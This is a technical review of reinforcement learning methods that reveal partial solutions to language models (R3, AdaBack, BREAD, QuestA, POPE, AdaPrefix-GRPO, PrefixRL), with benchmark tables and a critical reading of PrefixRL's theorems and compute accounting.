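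| Training | GSM8K | Average of eight tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on demonstrations | 41.6% | 60.2% |
| Then ordinary reinforcement learning | 44.7% | 61.5% |
| Then the backward order | 47.7% | 62.8% |
| Then R3, with mixed starting points | 50.5% | 65.6% |

In Pommerman, by contrast, the policy learned almost nothing from random starts along the demonstration. The difference is likely because the fine-tuned language model already solved about 60% of the test questions from the beginning, so every starting point produced successes. The order of starting points matters most when only the latest ones ever lead to success.

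The early cuts, which leave most of the work to the model, were the most valuable. Removing them from the training data hurt performance, while removing the latest cuts made little difference. Giving a higher reward for success from an earlier cut lowered average accuracy on three tasks from 63.8% to 60% or less. Xi and colleagues report the best score that each method reached during training, so these figures are somewhat optimistic.

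### Searching for a length for each problem

Problems differ in how much help they need, so AdaBack, a method by Amani and colleagues, keeps a separate range for the share of each problem's solution to reveal, initially 0 to 100%. It draws a share at random from this range. If the group's average reward reaches a threshold, the share becomes the new upper limit and the lower limit returns to zero. Otherwise, the share becomes the new lower limit.

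Suppose the first draw for a problem is 60% and the model does well. The next draw is then between 0 and 60%. If it is 20% and the model does badly, the following draw is between 20% and 60%. As the model improves, the upper limit moves towards zero. The trainer also occasionally reveals nothing, so that the model practises whole problems.

Amani and colleagues built an artificial task to show that revealing part of a solution can succeed where other methods fail. The input is a string of 16 bits. For each bit, the model writes one bit of its own choice and then a check bit, which must be 1 if the input bits and chosen bits so far contain an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. Guessing gets all 16 check bits right once in 65,536 attempts on average.

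With 1,024 training examples, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters learned this task in under 700 iterations of AdaBack. With fine-tuning followed by ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned only the output format. With R3, it reached a reward of 0.8 out of 1 after more than 16,000 iterations. R3 mixes all the starting points, which wastes most of the attempts in this task because those from almost every early starting point fail.

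On real mathematics problems, the differences were much smaller. The table gives accuracy for Llama 3 models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. The datasets get harder from left to right.

| Method | GSM8K, 1B | GSM8K, 3B | MATH, 1B | MATH, 3B | DeepScaleR, 1B | DeepScaleR, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, then GRPO | 36.7% | 72.7% | 7.4% | 17.7% | 7.1% | 9.1% |
| R3 | 41.5% | 74.2% | 7.8% | 19.2% | 6.6% | 9.6% |
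| AdaBack | 39.2% | 73.3% | 9.1% | 19.1% | 9.0% | 10.6% |

R3 did slightly better on the easiest dataset, where line breaks separate the steps cleanly, and AdaBack did slightly better on the hardest. AdaBack gave no benefit when ordinary training already solved nearly all the training problems, as it did for an instruction-tuned Llama model on MATH. It is also less suited to very large datasets, because each problem comes up too rarely in training for AdaBack to find the right share of the solution to reveal, so it has to rely on averages from other problems.

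BREAD, a method from Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *BREAD*, reveals part of a solution only when the model fails without it:

1. Sample eight attempts from the bare question. If at least one is correct, update on this group as usual.
2. If all eight fail, divide an expert's solution into ten pieces, add the first half to the question and sample eight more attempts.
3. If these all fail, reveal more. If they all succeed, reveal less. Halve the search range each time, and stop when a group contains both successes and failures.
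4. Update on that group.

The table compares BREAD with GRPO alone and with the best of three versions that first fine-tune on expert solutions. The models are Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion and 3 billion parameters.

| Model and data | GRPO | Best fine-tuning, then GRPO | BREAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, MATH | 59.0% | 77.4% | 78.8% |
| 3B, MATH | 68.1% | 84.6% | 84.3% |
| 1.5B, NuminaMath | 34.7% | 35.6% | 36.1% |
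| 3B, NuminaMath | 47.5% | 53.7% | 64.7% |

BREAD clearly beat the best fine-tuned version in only one of the four cases, but it needed expert solutions for only 37% of the samples on NuminaMath and 19% on MATH. In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues collected 500 problems that a fine-tuned model had failed three times in a row, then trained on 400 of them and tested on the other 100. BREAD kept improving on the test problems, while the other methods learned little.

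### Two lengths for the whole dataset

QuestA adds the partial solution to the question under the heading "Hint". Li and colleagues kept only problems that the model solved in at most half of its attempts even with the hint. They trained OpenMath-Nemotron-1.5B for 100 steps with half of each solution revealed, then for 1,900 steps with a quarter revealed. The table gives average accuracy without hints on five mathematics benchmarks.

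| Training | Steps | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 53.1% |
| Same problems without hints | 2,000 | 60.4% |
| Half revealed throughout | 2,000 | 60.3% |
| Half revealed, then a quarter | 1,100 | 61.1% |
| Half revealed, then a quarter | 2,000 | 63.3% |

The full method gained ten points, but training on the same problems without hints gained seven. The hints added the other three and roughly halved the number of steps needed to reach a given accuracy. Revealing half of each solution throughout was no better than revealing nothing. A further stage without hints brought no improvement, perhaps because revealing a quarter of a solution made the problems only slightly easier.

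Training also extended the range of problems the model could solve. Before training, it failed all 32 attempts at 11 of the 60 problems in the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a US mathematics competition. After training, it failed all 32 attempts at five.

### Why easy problems can slow hard ones

Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *POPE*, chose mathematics problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed in all 128 attempts. For each problem, they tried evenly spaced prefixes of a human solution and kept the shortest one that let the model succeed at least once. If none worked, they used a random prefix shorter than a quarter of the solution. They then trained on equal numbers of problems with and without the prefix, and kept each prefix the same length throughout.

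They also tested whether skills from easier problems could help instead. The table gives accuracy without any prefix. The hard problems are the 256 used in training, and the easy ones are those the model initially solved about 30% of the time. HMMT is another mathematics competition.

| Training problems | Hard, pass@1 | Hard, pass@16 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | HMMT 2025, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
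| None | 0.6% | 7.4% | 48.1% | 29.1% |
| Hard | 13.6% | 32.9% | 49.6% | 31.0% |
| Hard, with POPE | 15.5% | 42.5% | 53.1% | 37.8% |
| Hard and 256 easy | 8.2% | 23.8% | 57.2% | 37.2% |
| Hard and 256 easy, with POPE | 14.3% | 38.9% | 58.8% | 38.1% |
| Hard and 1,000 easy | 2.2% | 25.1% | 61.9% | 37.0% |
| Hard and 1,000 easy, with POPE | 14.0% | 36.4% | 62.0% | 40.5% |

Adding 1,000 easy problems cut single-attempt success on the hard ones from 13.6% to 2.2%. With POPE, it stayed at 14.0%. Qu and colleagues attribute the drop to ray interference, in which on-policy training tends to keep improving where it already earns reward, at the expense of progress elsewhere. The term comes from earlier reinforcement learning research.

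The variance calculation helps explain how this happens. A problem the model solves 30% of the time has about 200 times the variance of one it solves once in 1,000 attempts. All problems share the model's parameters, so the easy ones account for nearly all of the update. As training concentrates probability on approaches that work for easy problems, the model becomes less likely to try the unusual approach a hard problem needs. A prefix lets the model solve the hard problem more often, which gives that problem a larger share of the update.

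Qu and colleagues isolated the effect by training a model on just one hard problem and one easy one. The model learned the hard problem much more slowly when the easy problem was unrelated than when it trained on the hard problem alone. A closely related easy problem slowed learning far less. The model learned the hard problem fastest when POPE supplied a prefix.

An earlier version of the paper, *Learning to Reason on Hard Problems with Privileged On-Policy Exploration*, shows a similar pattern in an ordinary training run. The share of problems the model failed in all 16 attempts fell at first and then rose. After about 150 steps, the model could no longer solve some problems it had solved before training. Li and colleagues also found that training only on problems the model already solved nearly every time lowered pass@k for large k.

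Other ways of encouraging exploration didn't work. Qu and colleagues tried a bonus for more varied output and larger updates for rare successes. Both made the model's output increasingly random without making more problems solvable. Training directly for pass@k made results worse. It can't start progress on a problem the model never solves, because pass@k is then also zero.

POPE helped less on problems outside the training set. With 1,000 easy problems in the mixture, it made no difference on AIME and added 3.4 points on HMMT. Each competition has 30 problems, so 3.4 points is about one more problem solved per run.

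### Adjusting the length during training

The length that POPE chooses suits the model as it was before training. As the model improves, the same prefix can push its success rate towards 100%, where the update vanishes again. Beliaev's AdaPrefix-GRPO keeps measuring the success rate and adjusts the length to hold it near 50%:

1. Before training, test several lengths on a sample of problems, start with the one that gives about 50% success, and estimate each problem's difficulty.
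2. Every ten updates, compare the recent average success rate with 50% and change the base length by at most five percentage points.
3. Reveal up to 15 points more than the base length for harder problems and up to 15 points less for easier ones.
4. In about the last fifth of training, lower the maximum length steadily to zero.

The second step draws a straight line through the last two measurements and finds where it crosses 50%:

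new length = length + (0.5 − success rate) × (change in length) / (change in success rate)

If cutting the length from 60% to 56% lowered the success rate from 62% to 54%, each point of length changed the success rate by two points. The success rate is still four points above the 50% target, so the next length is 54%.

Beliaev trained Qwen3-1.7B on about 6,800 hard problems from the DeepMath dataset, which includes solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model. The table gives accuracy without a prefix on 1,000 problems held out from the same dataset. Every training method used the same amount of computation.

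| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No training | 22.8% |
| GRPO | 30.1% |
| Fine-tuning on the solutions, then GRPO | 33.1% |
| Fixed lengths for each problem (PrefixRL) | 36.2% |
| One steadily shrinking length (Prefix-RFT) | 36.8% |
| AdaPrefix-GRPO | 48.2% |

The pass@16 score also rose, from 35.1% with GRPO to 56.3%, so the model didn't improve its single attempts by making its answers less varied. After training, it solved about 17% of the problems that it had initially failed in all 16 attempts. The gain over GRPO was 22 points for a model with 0.6 billion parameters and 9 points for one with 4 billion. The smaller model has more to gain from a prefix because it fails more problems on every attempt.

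Constantly adjusting how much of the solution is revealed seems to matter more than withdrawing it at the end. Adjustment without the final withdrawal reached 44.8% accuracy, while adding the withdrawal to fixed lengths raised accuracy only to 38.7%.

The comparison has some weaknesses. It leaves out the computation used to measure difficulty before training. Prefixed attempts are shorter, so AdaPrefix-GRPO made about 240 updates with the computation GRPO used for 112. GRPO remained far behind when Beliaev let it make as many updates, but that is still a short run. The PrefixRL baseline also used the reference solutions, whereas Setlur and colleagues designed that method to reuse a model's own correct attempts.

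### Prefixes, hints and plans

R3, AdaBack and AdaPrefix-GRPO put the partial solution at the start of the answer, and the model continues from there. BREAD, QuestA and POPE add the partial solution to the question instead, and the model writes the answer from the first token.

A prefix puts the model in a state it could also reach from the bare question by writing the same tokens itself. If it does, what it learned from that state applies directly. A hint stays in the prompt throughout the episode but is absent at test time, so the model never encounters exactly the same state again. PSDP's argument for learning backwards therefore applies to prefixes but not strictly to hints.

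One advantage of hints over prefixes is that the model writes the start of the answer itself, so the update trains that part too. Training with prefixes leaves the start untrained unless some episodes omit the prefix.

POPE's prompt tells the model to study the partial solution and complete it. Qu and colleagues state that this isn't a hard reset, and they rely on the model's ability to follow the instruction. They expect the model to reach internal states similar to those it would reach unaided, which would help the gains persist without the partial solution.

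A plan or a list of subgoals is even less like a reset, because the model still has to carry out the whole solution in every attempt. In Amani and colleagues' formula p^n, a prefix lowers n, the number of steps left, whereas a plan can raise p, the chance of getting each step right. Plans can be just as useful as prefixes. In the ten-step example, a plan that raised p from 0.6 to 0.8 would bring the success rate to 10.7%, compared with 7.8% from revealing five steps.

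### Imitating the prefix as well

All six methods leave the revealed text out of the update. *Blending Supervised and Reinforcement Fine-Tuning with Prefix Sampling* (2025) introduces Prefix-RFT, which combines imitation of demonstrations with reinforcement learning. It samples prefixes from the demonstrations, has the model complete them, and trains on both the prefix and the completion.

Imitating the prefix makes the model more likely to write it without help. This addresses the main weakness of a reset, that the model may never reach the supplied state on its own. But imitation also trains the model on off-policy actions, which a reset avoids, and so risks pushing it towards text unlike its own. According to the paper, Prefix-RFT learned problems that reinforcement learning alone could not. Beliaev describes the Prefix-RFT baseline only as a shrinking prefix length, so its 36.8% in the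 table may not reflect the effect of imitation.

### Who supplies the solution

Revealing part of a solution requires a correct solution to each hard problem, as well as an answer that a program can check. POPE used solutions written by people, while QuestA and AdaPrefix-GRPO used solutions from DeepSeek-R1. A stronger model can't supply solutions to problems that no model can solve. People have written solutions to most competition problems, but these are usually short and polished, while a reasoning model tries ideas, checks them and backtracks. Qu and colleagues note that paying people to write solutions the way a reasoning model does would be too expensive.

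This mismatch does the most harm when the model has to imitate the solutions. Fine-tuning Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the full human solutions lowered its AIME 2025 score from 48% to 34%, whereas POPE raised it to 53% using prefixes of the same solutions. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned small models on 1,000 reasoning traces from much stronger ones. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH fell from 49% to 43% or 41%, depending on which model had written the traces, while the 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy hardly changed.

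Zhang and colleagues use a random walk to explain why such traces can still be good places to start. Suppose an expert crosses 100 squares in ten jumps of ten squares each. The student can move only one square at a time, and at first goes left or right at random. It can't copy any of the jumps, so imitation teaches it nothing. Moving at random, it typically takes about 100 steps to get ten squares away and about 10,000 to get 100 squares away. But if it starts from the squares where the expert landed, working backward from the end, it has to cross only ten squares at a time.

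The student model still has to be able to complete the solution from the part it is shown. Zhang and colleagues point out that a small model may be unable to follow an expert's argument even when it has the full solution. Qu and colleagues expect that a model without the necessary knowledge may have to train on the solution directly.

Finding suitable problems and prefixes also takes compute. POPE selects its hard problems by making 128 attempts at each candidate, with up to 32,768 tokens per attempt, so a single problem can take up to 4.2 million tokens.

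Correct attempts by a model of the same kind would avoid most of the mismatch in style, but they are rare on hard problems. Beliaev got 46.2% accuracy with prefixes from such attempts and 48.2% with prefixes from the reference solutions, a difference within the margin of error. A trainer who has already generated many attempts at a problem may therefore not need a reference solution.

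## PrefixRL and the reuse of a model's own correct traces

Even when a model nearly always fails a problem, repeated sampling may eventually produce a correct attempt. Earlier training runs and ordinary use of the model also produce such attempts. PrefixRL, by Setlur and colleagues, takes its starting states from these attempts, so it needs neither human solutions nor a stronger model, as long as a program can check the answers.

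### One correct trace, three starting points

The procedure has four steps:

1. For each hard problem, sample attempts from the base model (the model before reinforcement learning) until one reaches the correct answer, and keep that trace.
2. Cut the trace at three random points between 40% and 80% of its length, and attach each of the three prefixes to the problem.
3. Train on the prefixed problems and the originals together, in a ratio of three to one. Sample eight attempts at each problem in the batch and check the final answers.
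4. Compare each attempt's reward with the average of its group, and update the model only on the tokens it has just written.

The prefixes stay the same throughout training. If the base model's success rate on a problem is p, the first step takes 1/p attempts on average.

The cuts come late in the trace because a prefix helps little until it includes the main idea of the solution. On five example problems, the success rate stayed near zero as the prefix grew, then jumped once the prefix included a decisive idea, such as a lemma of Erdős. If that idea appears 60% of the way through, each random cut has an even chance of including it, and there is a 7/8 chance that at least one of the three cuts does.

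The model can write up to 16,384 new tokens on any problem, even when the prefix takes up 12,000 to 14,000. A prefixed attempt can therefore be almost twice as long in total as an ordinary one, although most completions of long prefixes are short.

The first step checks only the final answer, so a trace that guesses it correctly after faulty reasoning also passes. Such guesses make up a larger share of the successes when real solutions are very rare.

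### Training on the same traces directly

The two usual ways to reuse a model's own correct traces are supervised fine-tuning and importance-weighted reinforcement learning. Setlur and colleagues tested both methods on the traces from which PrefixRL's prefixes were taken.

Fine-tuning before reinforcement learning raised pass@1, but pass@64 began to fall after about 100 iterations of reinforcement learning. The model's solutions had become less varied. The entropy of its next-token choices, which measures how spread out its probabilities are, dropped sharply during fine-tuning and later fell as low as 0.01, roughly the entropy of a choice between two tokens with probabilities of 99.9% and 0.1%. At such low entropy, a model writes much the same solution every time, so extra attempts seldom produce anything new. PrefixRL kept most of the original entropy.

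One trace for each of 1,000 problems is a small dataset for fine-tuning. More traces would reduce the loss of variety but take more compute to sample. Stopping fine-tuning early can leave the model undertrained.

Importance weighting runs into a different problem. The base model wrote the traces, so at first they are off-policy only because the trainer kept the rare successes and discarded the rest. If a is the base model's success rate on the problem, the exact weight for a stored trace is

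weight = a × (current policy's probability of the trace) / (base model's probability of the trace)

At the first update the two policies are identical, so the weight is a. A trace that took 1,000 attempts to find counts about a thousandth as much as a fresh attempt. This weighting is statistically correct, but it brings back the tiny average gradient that makes ordinary training slow on hard problems. As the policy changes, the weight also becomes unstable, as it does for any long sequence.

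Setlur and colleagues therefore used an update called CISPO, which limits the weight of each token separately. They added the stored trace only when all the model's own attempts had failed. The gradient's size stayed moderate for a while and then spiked, and the training reward collapsed. It is hard to judge how well they set up this baseline, because the printed formula prevents weights from falling below 0.01, but the text describes clipping large weights at that value.

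PrefixRL's gradients were larger on average and less noisy than those of either ordinary or importance-weighted reinforcement learning. They were less noisy partly because the attempts were shorter, with the model writing less than half as many tokens per batch as in ordinary training.

A third baseline, LUFFY (Yan and colleagues, 2025), puts one stored trace into each group alongside seven fresh attempts. If all seven fail, the average reward is 1/8 rather than 0, so the update no longer vanishes. After division by the standard deviation, the stored trace has an advantage of +2.65 and each failure has −0.38. But the current model didn't write the only text with a positive advantage, so the trace is a training target again. LUFFY rescales the importance weights to make training on it workable. Setlur and colleagues tried three settings for the rescaling before choosing one.

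### Three theorems

Setlur and colleagues prove three results about PrefixRL. The proofs assume that every stored trace is correct and that the policy class contains a policy μ that writes each stored trace with probability 1.

The first theorem shows that any optimal policy for the mixture of prefixed and original problems is also optimal for the original problems. The reward on each problem is at most 1, and the policy μ earns 1 on all of them because it completes the stored trace after any prefix. Any policy with the highest total reward must therefore earn 1 on every problem, including the originals.

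This theorem applies only to policies that reach the maximum reward. Three quarters of the training problems have a prefix, so a model could earn 75% of the maximum by solving every prefixed problem and none of the original ones.

The second theorem limits how far the trained policy falls short of the best one. With T updates, N completions per update, a class F of value functions and a permitted failure probability δ, the loss is at most of the order of

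√(KL(μ‖π₀)/T) + √(log(T|F|/δ)/N)

where π₀ is the base model. The first term measures how far training has to move the model, and the second is the error in the estimated values. The bound contains no coverage ratio because the starting states lie on the path of μ, the policy used for comparison.

The algorithm in the proof differs from the one in the experiments. The proof's version draws starting points from the whole trace, including the beginning. Half the time, it plays the trace's next token before letting the current policy continue, so the learner directly tries a token known to work. It updates the policy with natural policy gradient, as in DR-PO's theory, and its final policy is a random mixture of all the versions produced during training. In the experiments, PrefixRL uses a few fixed cuts, never deliberately plays the trace's next token, and keeps a single trained model.

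The third theorem is the worst-case separation from ordinary training described earlier. Its example is a hidden string of H binary choices. Only the exact string earns a reward, and the initial policy picks either option with equal probability at each step. With H = 50, a billion ordinary episodes have less than a one-in-a-million chance of earning the reward even once.

However, this comparison gives PrefixRL the correct string without counting the attempts needed to find it. Sampling it from the initial policy would take 2^50 attempts on average, the same wait that makes ordinary training impractical. The theorem therefore supports reusing a correct trace that already exists, but it doesn't show that a model gains by sampling its own traces first. Whether it does depends on how rare successes are.

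### Whether the bound grows with the length of the trace

Setlur and colleagues state that KL(μ‖π₀) grows only as log R if the traces come from at most R attempts per problem, but this claim uses a different μ from the one in the proof. If it held for the μ in the proof, the second theorem would be very favourable, since even a million attempts would give a KL of only about 14.

In the proof, μ writes one particular trace with certainty. For a single problem, the divergence is then

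KL(μ‖π₀) = −log π₀(trace)

which adds up −log of the base model's probability for every token. The formal assumption in the appendix uses this quantity, averaged over the problems. It generally grows in proportion to the length of the trace.

The log R figure applies to a policy that produces only the base model's correct traces, in the same relative proportions as the base model. If the base model succeeds with probability a, this policy makes each correct trace 1/a times as probable, so its divergence from π₀ is exactly log(1/a), or about log R, regardless of trace length.

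The two quantities are related by

−log π₀(trace) = log(1/a) + log(1/q)

where q is the share of the base model's successes that match the stored trace word for word. For a long trace, q is usually minute, because a solution can be worded in an astronomical number of ways.

Suppose a trace has 10,000 tokens, the base model typically gives each one a probability of 74%, and a success takes 1,000 attempts. Then log R is 6.9, while −log π₀(trace) is about 3,000. With the constant from the proof, bringing the first term of the bound down to 0.1 takes about 1,400 updates using log R and 600,000 using −log π₀(trace), compared with the 400 updates in the main experiments.

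Both statements can hold only if the base model writes nearly the same text whenever it succeeds. In this example, it would have to give the trace's tokens an average probability of about 99.93%. The hidden string meets the condition, because only one correct answer exists and q is 1. But R is then about 2^H, so log R grows in proportion to the length. For a long reasoning trace found after a moderate number of attempts, the log R claim doesn't hold for the μ in the proof.

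The claim would hold if the trainer drew a fresh correct trace for every training sample, because the starting states would then match those of the second policy. That would require many correct traces per problem, each taking about R attempts to find, whereas PrefixRL keeps one.

The proof also appears to lose a factor of H. The performance difference lemma sums the advantages over all H steps, but the algorithm draws positions uniformly, which gives their average. In the 20-step combination lock, a policy that guesses at random falls short of the best one by almost exactly 1, which is the sum of the correct actions' advantages. Their average is only 0.05. Restoring the factor multiplies the value error by H and the first term by √H, so the 600,000 updates become six billion. The bound is still polynomial, so the contrast with exponential waiting holds, but it can't explain why a few hundred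 updates were enough in practice.

### Counting the initial sampling

The argument for sampling first is that training can then reuse a success many times. Suppose the base model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts. With batches of 128 problems and eight attempts at each, ordinary training on 1,000 problems makes about 410 attempts at this one in 400 iterations. Unless the model improves during those attempts, there is a 66% chance that they all fail. The trainer would use any success for one update and then discard it. PrefixRL makes about 1,000 attempts to find one success, then starts roughly 300 training attempts from its prefixes.

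The initial attempts take a lot of compute, and Setlur and colleagues include all of them in the comparison, even the failed ones. Using the estimate given earlier, they count 2N operations for each token sampled from a model with N parameters, and another 6N for each token used in an update, because the update also needs a backward pass.

Sampling a million initial attempts (1,000 for each of 1,000 problems) from an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 1.6 × 10^20 operations if each attempt is 10,000 tokens long. An ordinary training run of 400 iterations takes about 2.6 × 10^20. Leaving out the initial search would therefore greatly understate the computation PrefixRL requires. If the traces already exist from earlier work, the search isn't needed.

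The count excludes the attempts used to select the problems, up to 512 per candidate. This doesn't favour any method, since all of them train on the same problems, but someone starting from scratch would have to make those attempts too.

### Results on mathematics problems

Setlur and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on long reasoning traces, then chose 1,000 training problems from DAPO and OMNI-MATH on which the fine-tuned model had a pass@512 of zero. They also trained Qwen3-4B.

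A model may still be able to solve a problem on which its pass@512 is zero. At a true success rate of 1 in 1,000, all 512 attempts fail 60% of the time. PrefixRL's first step also requires a correct trace for every problem, so the model that supplied the traces had solved every training problem at least once.

The table gives PrefixRL's lead in percentage points. All scores are for problems without a prefix.

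| Model and test | Compared with | PrefixRL's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, training problems | Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | Over 45 |
| Qwen, training problems | Best baseline | 30 |
| Llama, AIME 2025, pass@1 | Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning, with equal compute | 12 |
| Llama, AIME 2025, pass@1 | Unnamed comparator at 38.2% | 23.1 (to 61.3%) |
| Llama, HMMT 2025, pass@1 | Unnamed comparator at 29.2% | 20.2 (to 49.4%) |

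The text doesn't name the model that scored 38.2% and 29.2%. It can't be the fine-tuned baseline, because PrefixRL's 12-point lead over that baseline puts it at about 49% on AIME. It is most likely Llama either before reinforcement learning or after ordinary reinforcement learning. The 12-point lead is the better measure of what PrefixRL adds, because the fine-tuned baseline had the same traces and the same compute. On a 30-problem competition, that lead is three to four more problems solved per run.

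The best baseline was fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, despite its loss of variety. PrefixRL matched its accuracy on the training problems with half the compute, including the initial search. With Llama, PrefixRL's final accuracy was more than three times as high, which implies that the baseline solved only about a fifth of the problems. Raising the group size in ordinary training from 8 to 64 attempts brought only slow improvement.

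PrefixRL also improved the model on more of the training problems. Ordinary training improved it on a small subset, probably those where it happened to succeed early, and barely changed its performance on the rest. With PrefixRL, pass@32 on these problems kept rising, while the baselines levelled off. On AIME, HMMT and 200 problems from IMO-AnswerBench, PrefixRL beat the baselines, including LUFFY and importance weighting, by more than ten points in pass@k for k up to 64.

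These experiments are a good test of whether a reset can overcome the zero update, because the methods share a model, a set of problems and a compute budget. They are weaker evidence about problems that are hard for every model. A larger model may easily solve a problem that an 8-billion-parameter model fails on, and could then supply many correct traces with little compute. If no model ever solves a problem, the first step never ends and PrefixRL has nothing to reset to.

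The search is also unusually fast in competition mathematics, because an attempt is a single piece of text and a program can check the answer instantly. By contrast, if one attempt at a programming task took ten minutes, 1,000 attempts in sequence would take almost a week.

### Prefixes from another model

The traces can come from a different model. When Setlur and colleagues trained Llama on prefixes of Qwen's correct traces, it did about as well on the training problems and AIME as when they used prefixes of its own. Finding correct traces also took less compute, because Qwen solved the problems more often.

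In the reverse direction, Llama's traces took more compute to find and helped Qwen noticeably less. Setlur and colleagues suggest that a weaker model's traces are less likely to contain the ideas that make a problem solvable. The experiment used only two models and one set of problems, so it can't separate the effect of the source model's strength from the effect of how well its style suits the learner.

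Traces from weaker models may still be useful for exploration. *Boosting LLM Exploration via Weak-Model Guidance in RLVR* (2026) uses prefixes from small auxiliary models to push the larger model being trained away from its usual ways of reasoning. It measures the larger model's uncertainty at each step of the small model's solution. This uncertainty starts high and falls as the larger model adapts to the unfamiliar text. The method cuts the prefix just before the largest fall, which leaves the larger model most of the reasoning to do. PrefixRL instead uses prefixes to bring the model closer to a correct answer.

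### An independent comparison and larger models

Beliaev ran PrefixRL on Qwen3-1.7B as a baseline for AdaPrefix-GRPO. On held-out problems, it beat both GRPO and fine-tuning followed by GRPO, as the previous section reported. The table gives accuracy on the other tests.

| Test | GRPO | Fine-tuning, then GRPO | PrefixRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 91.3% | 91.8% | 90.4% |
| MATH-500 | 63.7% | 64.7% | 65.4% |
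| AMC 2023 | 37.9% | 39.8% | 43.1% |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 10.1% | 11.0% | 13.7% |

PrefixRL scored highest on the three harder tests, but its leads were within the margins of error, which are about four points for MATH-500 and eight to nine for the two competitions. The gains are in the same direction as in the original results but much smaller. PrefixRL's answers were also no shorter than GRPO's, whereas Setlur and colleagues found that PrefixRL shortened answers.

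Several differences could explain the smaller gains. Beliaev used reference solutions and a much shorter run, turned off the model's long reasoning mode, and trained only a small set of added parameters. Beliaev was also promoting a rival method, but did search for good prefix lengths for PrefixRL.

Other methods collect prefixes during training instead of searching for them beforehand. *PROS* (Huang and Wan, 2026) starts from the observation that attempts at the same problem often begin in similar ways, so writing each one from the start repeats work. It attaches promising openings from past attempts to the problems and uses these extended problems in later iterations. A statistical model estimates the success rate from each opening, and training favours the openings whose outcome is most uncertain. The paper reports faster training and higher accuracy than strong baselines.

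Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Pass-Rate Control*, apply a related idea to models with 14 and 32 billion parameters that fix software bugs. If only one or two of eight attempts succeed, their method restarts from part of a successful attempt. If six or seven succeed, it restarts from part of a failed attempt, which makes the task harder. It rebuilds the state of the files by rerunning the saved commands.

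On SWE-bench Verified, a test of real programming tasks, the 14-billion-parameter model matched the baseline's best score after 66 hours instead of 133. The 32-billion-parameter model took 173 hours instead of 268. The smaller model's best score rose from 27.4% to 29.5%. Each result appears to come from a single training run.

Prefixes from a model's own attempts can speed up training on longer tasks and with larger models than those in the PrefixRL experiments. But Zhu and colleagues discard the group of eight attempts at a problem when all of them fail, and PrefixRL was designed for such problems. In their tests with a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics, restarting only from successful attempts reduced the number of updates needed from 211 to 186. Restarting from failed attempts as well reduced it to 110, so most of the gain came from the failed attempts, which make easy problems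 harder.

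## Why training with a prefix helps without one

In the main PrefixRL runs, a quarter of the training problems had no prefix, so the model also practised writing complete solutions. But Setlur and colleagues found that a model can improve on the original problems even when every training problem has a prefix. They call this back-generalization, and their theorems don't explain it.

It is puzzling that training with a prefix helps without one, because the training directly changes only what the model does after the prefix. In the corridor example, practice on square 3 helped from the ordinary start only when the policy reached that square by luck. A language model is very unlikely to reach a long prefix this way. If it gives each token of a 2,000-token prefix a probability of 74%, it writes that prefix about once in 10^261 attempts. If the model stored a separate entry for each text, training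 after the prefix would therefore give it practically no benefit when it started without the prefix.

A language model uses the same parameters for every text, so training it to continue from a prefix also changes how it answers the problem without the prefix. This can improve those answers, but isn't guaranteed to. In the two-step task where PSDP failed, sharing a rule between states led the learner to choose the wrong first action.

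When the training mixture includes bare problems, a small amount of transfer from prefixed problems may be enough for ordinary training to produce the rest of the improvement. If transfer raised the success rate on a bare problem from 0.1% to 5%, the share of eight-attempt groups with at least one success would rise from 0.8% to 34%. The clearest evidence for back-generalization therefore comes from runs in which every problem has a prefix.

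### Training on one part of the trace

Setlur and colleagues measured how far the improvement spreads by training with prefix lengths from a limited band and testing the model at every length, including no prefix. When the band included fairly short prefixes, accuracy rose first near the band, then at shorter lengths, and eventually on problems with no prefix. A backward curriculum produces a similar progression by moving the starting point, but here the starting points stayed in the same band throughout training.

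When training used only very long prefixes, performance on the bare problems took much longer to improve, but the improvement was still measurable after 800 training steps, twice as many as in the main experiments. When Llama trained on very long prefixes from Qwen's traces, little of the improvement carried over to the bare problems even after 800 steps. Qwen's prefixes worked about as well as Llama's own in the main experiments, but those runs used shorter prefixes and included bare problems.

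One likely reason is that a long prefix already contains the difficult choices, so the model practises finishing a solution rather than finding one, as it must at test time. *Learning to Reason on Hard Problems with Privileged On-Policy Exploration*, the earlier version of the POPE paper, also warns that a partial solution that makes a problem too easy prevents transfer. The value of early cuts in R3 fits this pattern, as does QuestA's failure to gain from revealing half of every solution throughout training.

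### Strategies that spread to the bare problem

Setlur and colleagues also followed individual strategies during training. They trained the model for 100 steps on two hard problems, using prefixes from a single trace per problem, each longer than 40% of the trace. They then searched the prefixes, the model's continuations, and the early part of its answers without a prefix for a keyword that indicated a strategy.

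For one problem, more than half of the prefixes mentioned the Erdős–Gallai theorem, which determines whether a network can have a given number of links at each point. At first, the model used this theorem in nearly 90% of its continuations. That share fell steadily during training, while the share using another strategy, which the paper labels "Dirichlet Theorem", grew from under 2%. The same shift occurred when the model answered the problem without a prefix, including in early parts of answers that it had never trained on.

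For the other problem, over 90% of the prefixes didn't contain the keyword, yet its frequency in the continuations still rose and fell with its frequency in answers generated without a prefix. A keyword shows only that an answer mentions a strategy, though, and two problems are too few to show how common this behaviour is.

In a further test, the model received a different problem with its full solution before the one it had to solve. Two of the three problems in this test were about networks:

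- In a league with divisions of 16 and 14 teams, every team has played the others in its division. What is the smallest number of games per team that extra matches between the divisions can make equal for all?
- Among 300 people, nobody has more than k − 1 friends. What is the smallest k for which it may be impossible to add friendships until everyone has exactly k?

The third problem was about projecting a sphere onto a plane.

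Setlur and colleagues trained the model on the league problem with the friendship problem and its solution as context. The model then reached a pass@4 of 63% on the league problem and 60% on the friendship problem, which it never had to answer in training. Ordinary training on the league problem alone reached 18% on that problem and transferred little to the other. Swapping the problems' roles also produced large gains on both. When the context was an unrelated problem, the result was about the same as with ordinary training.

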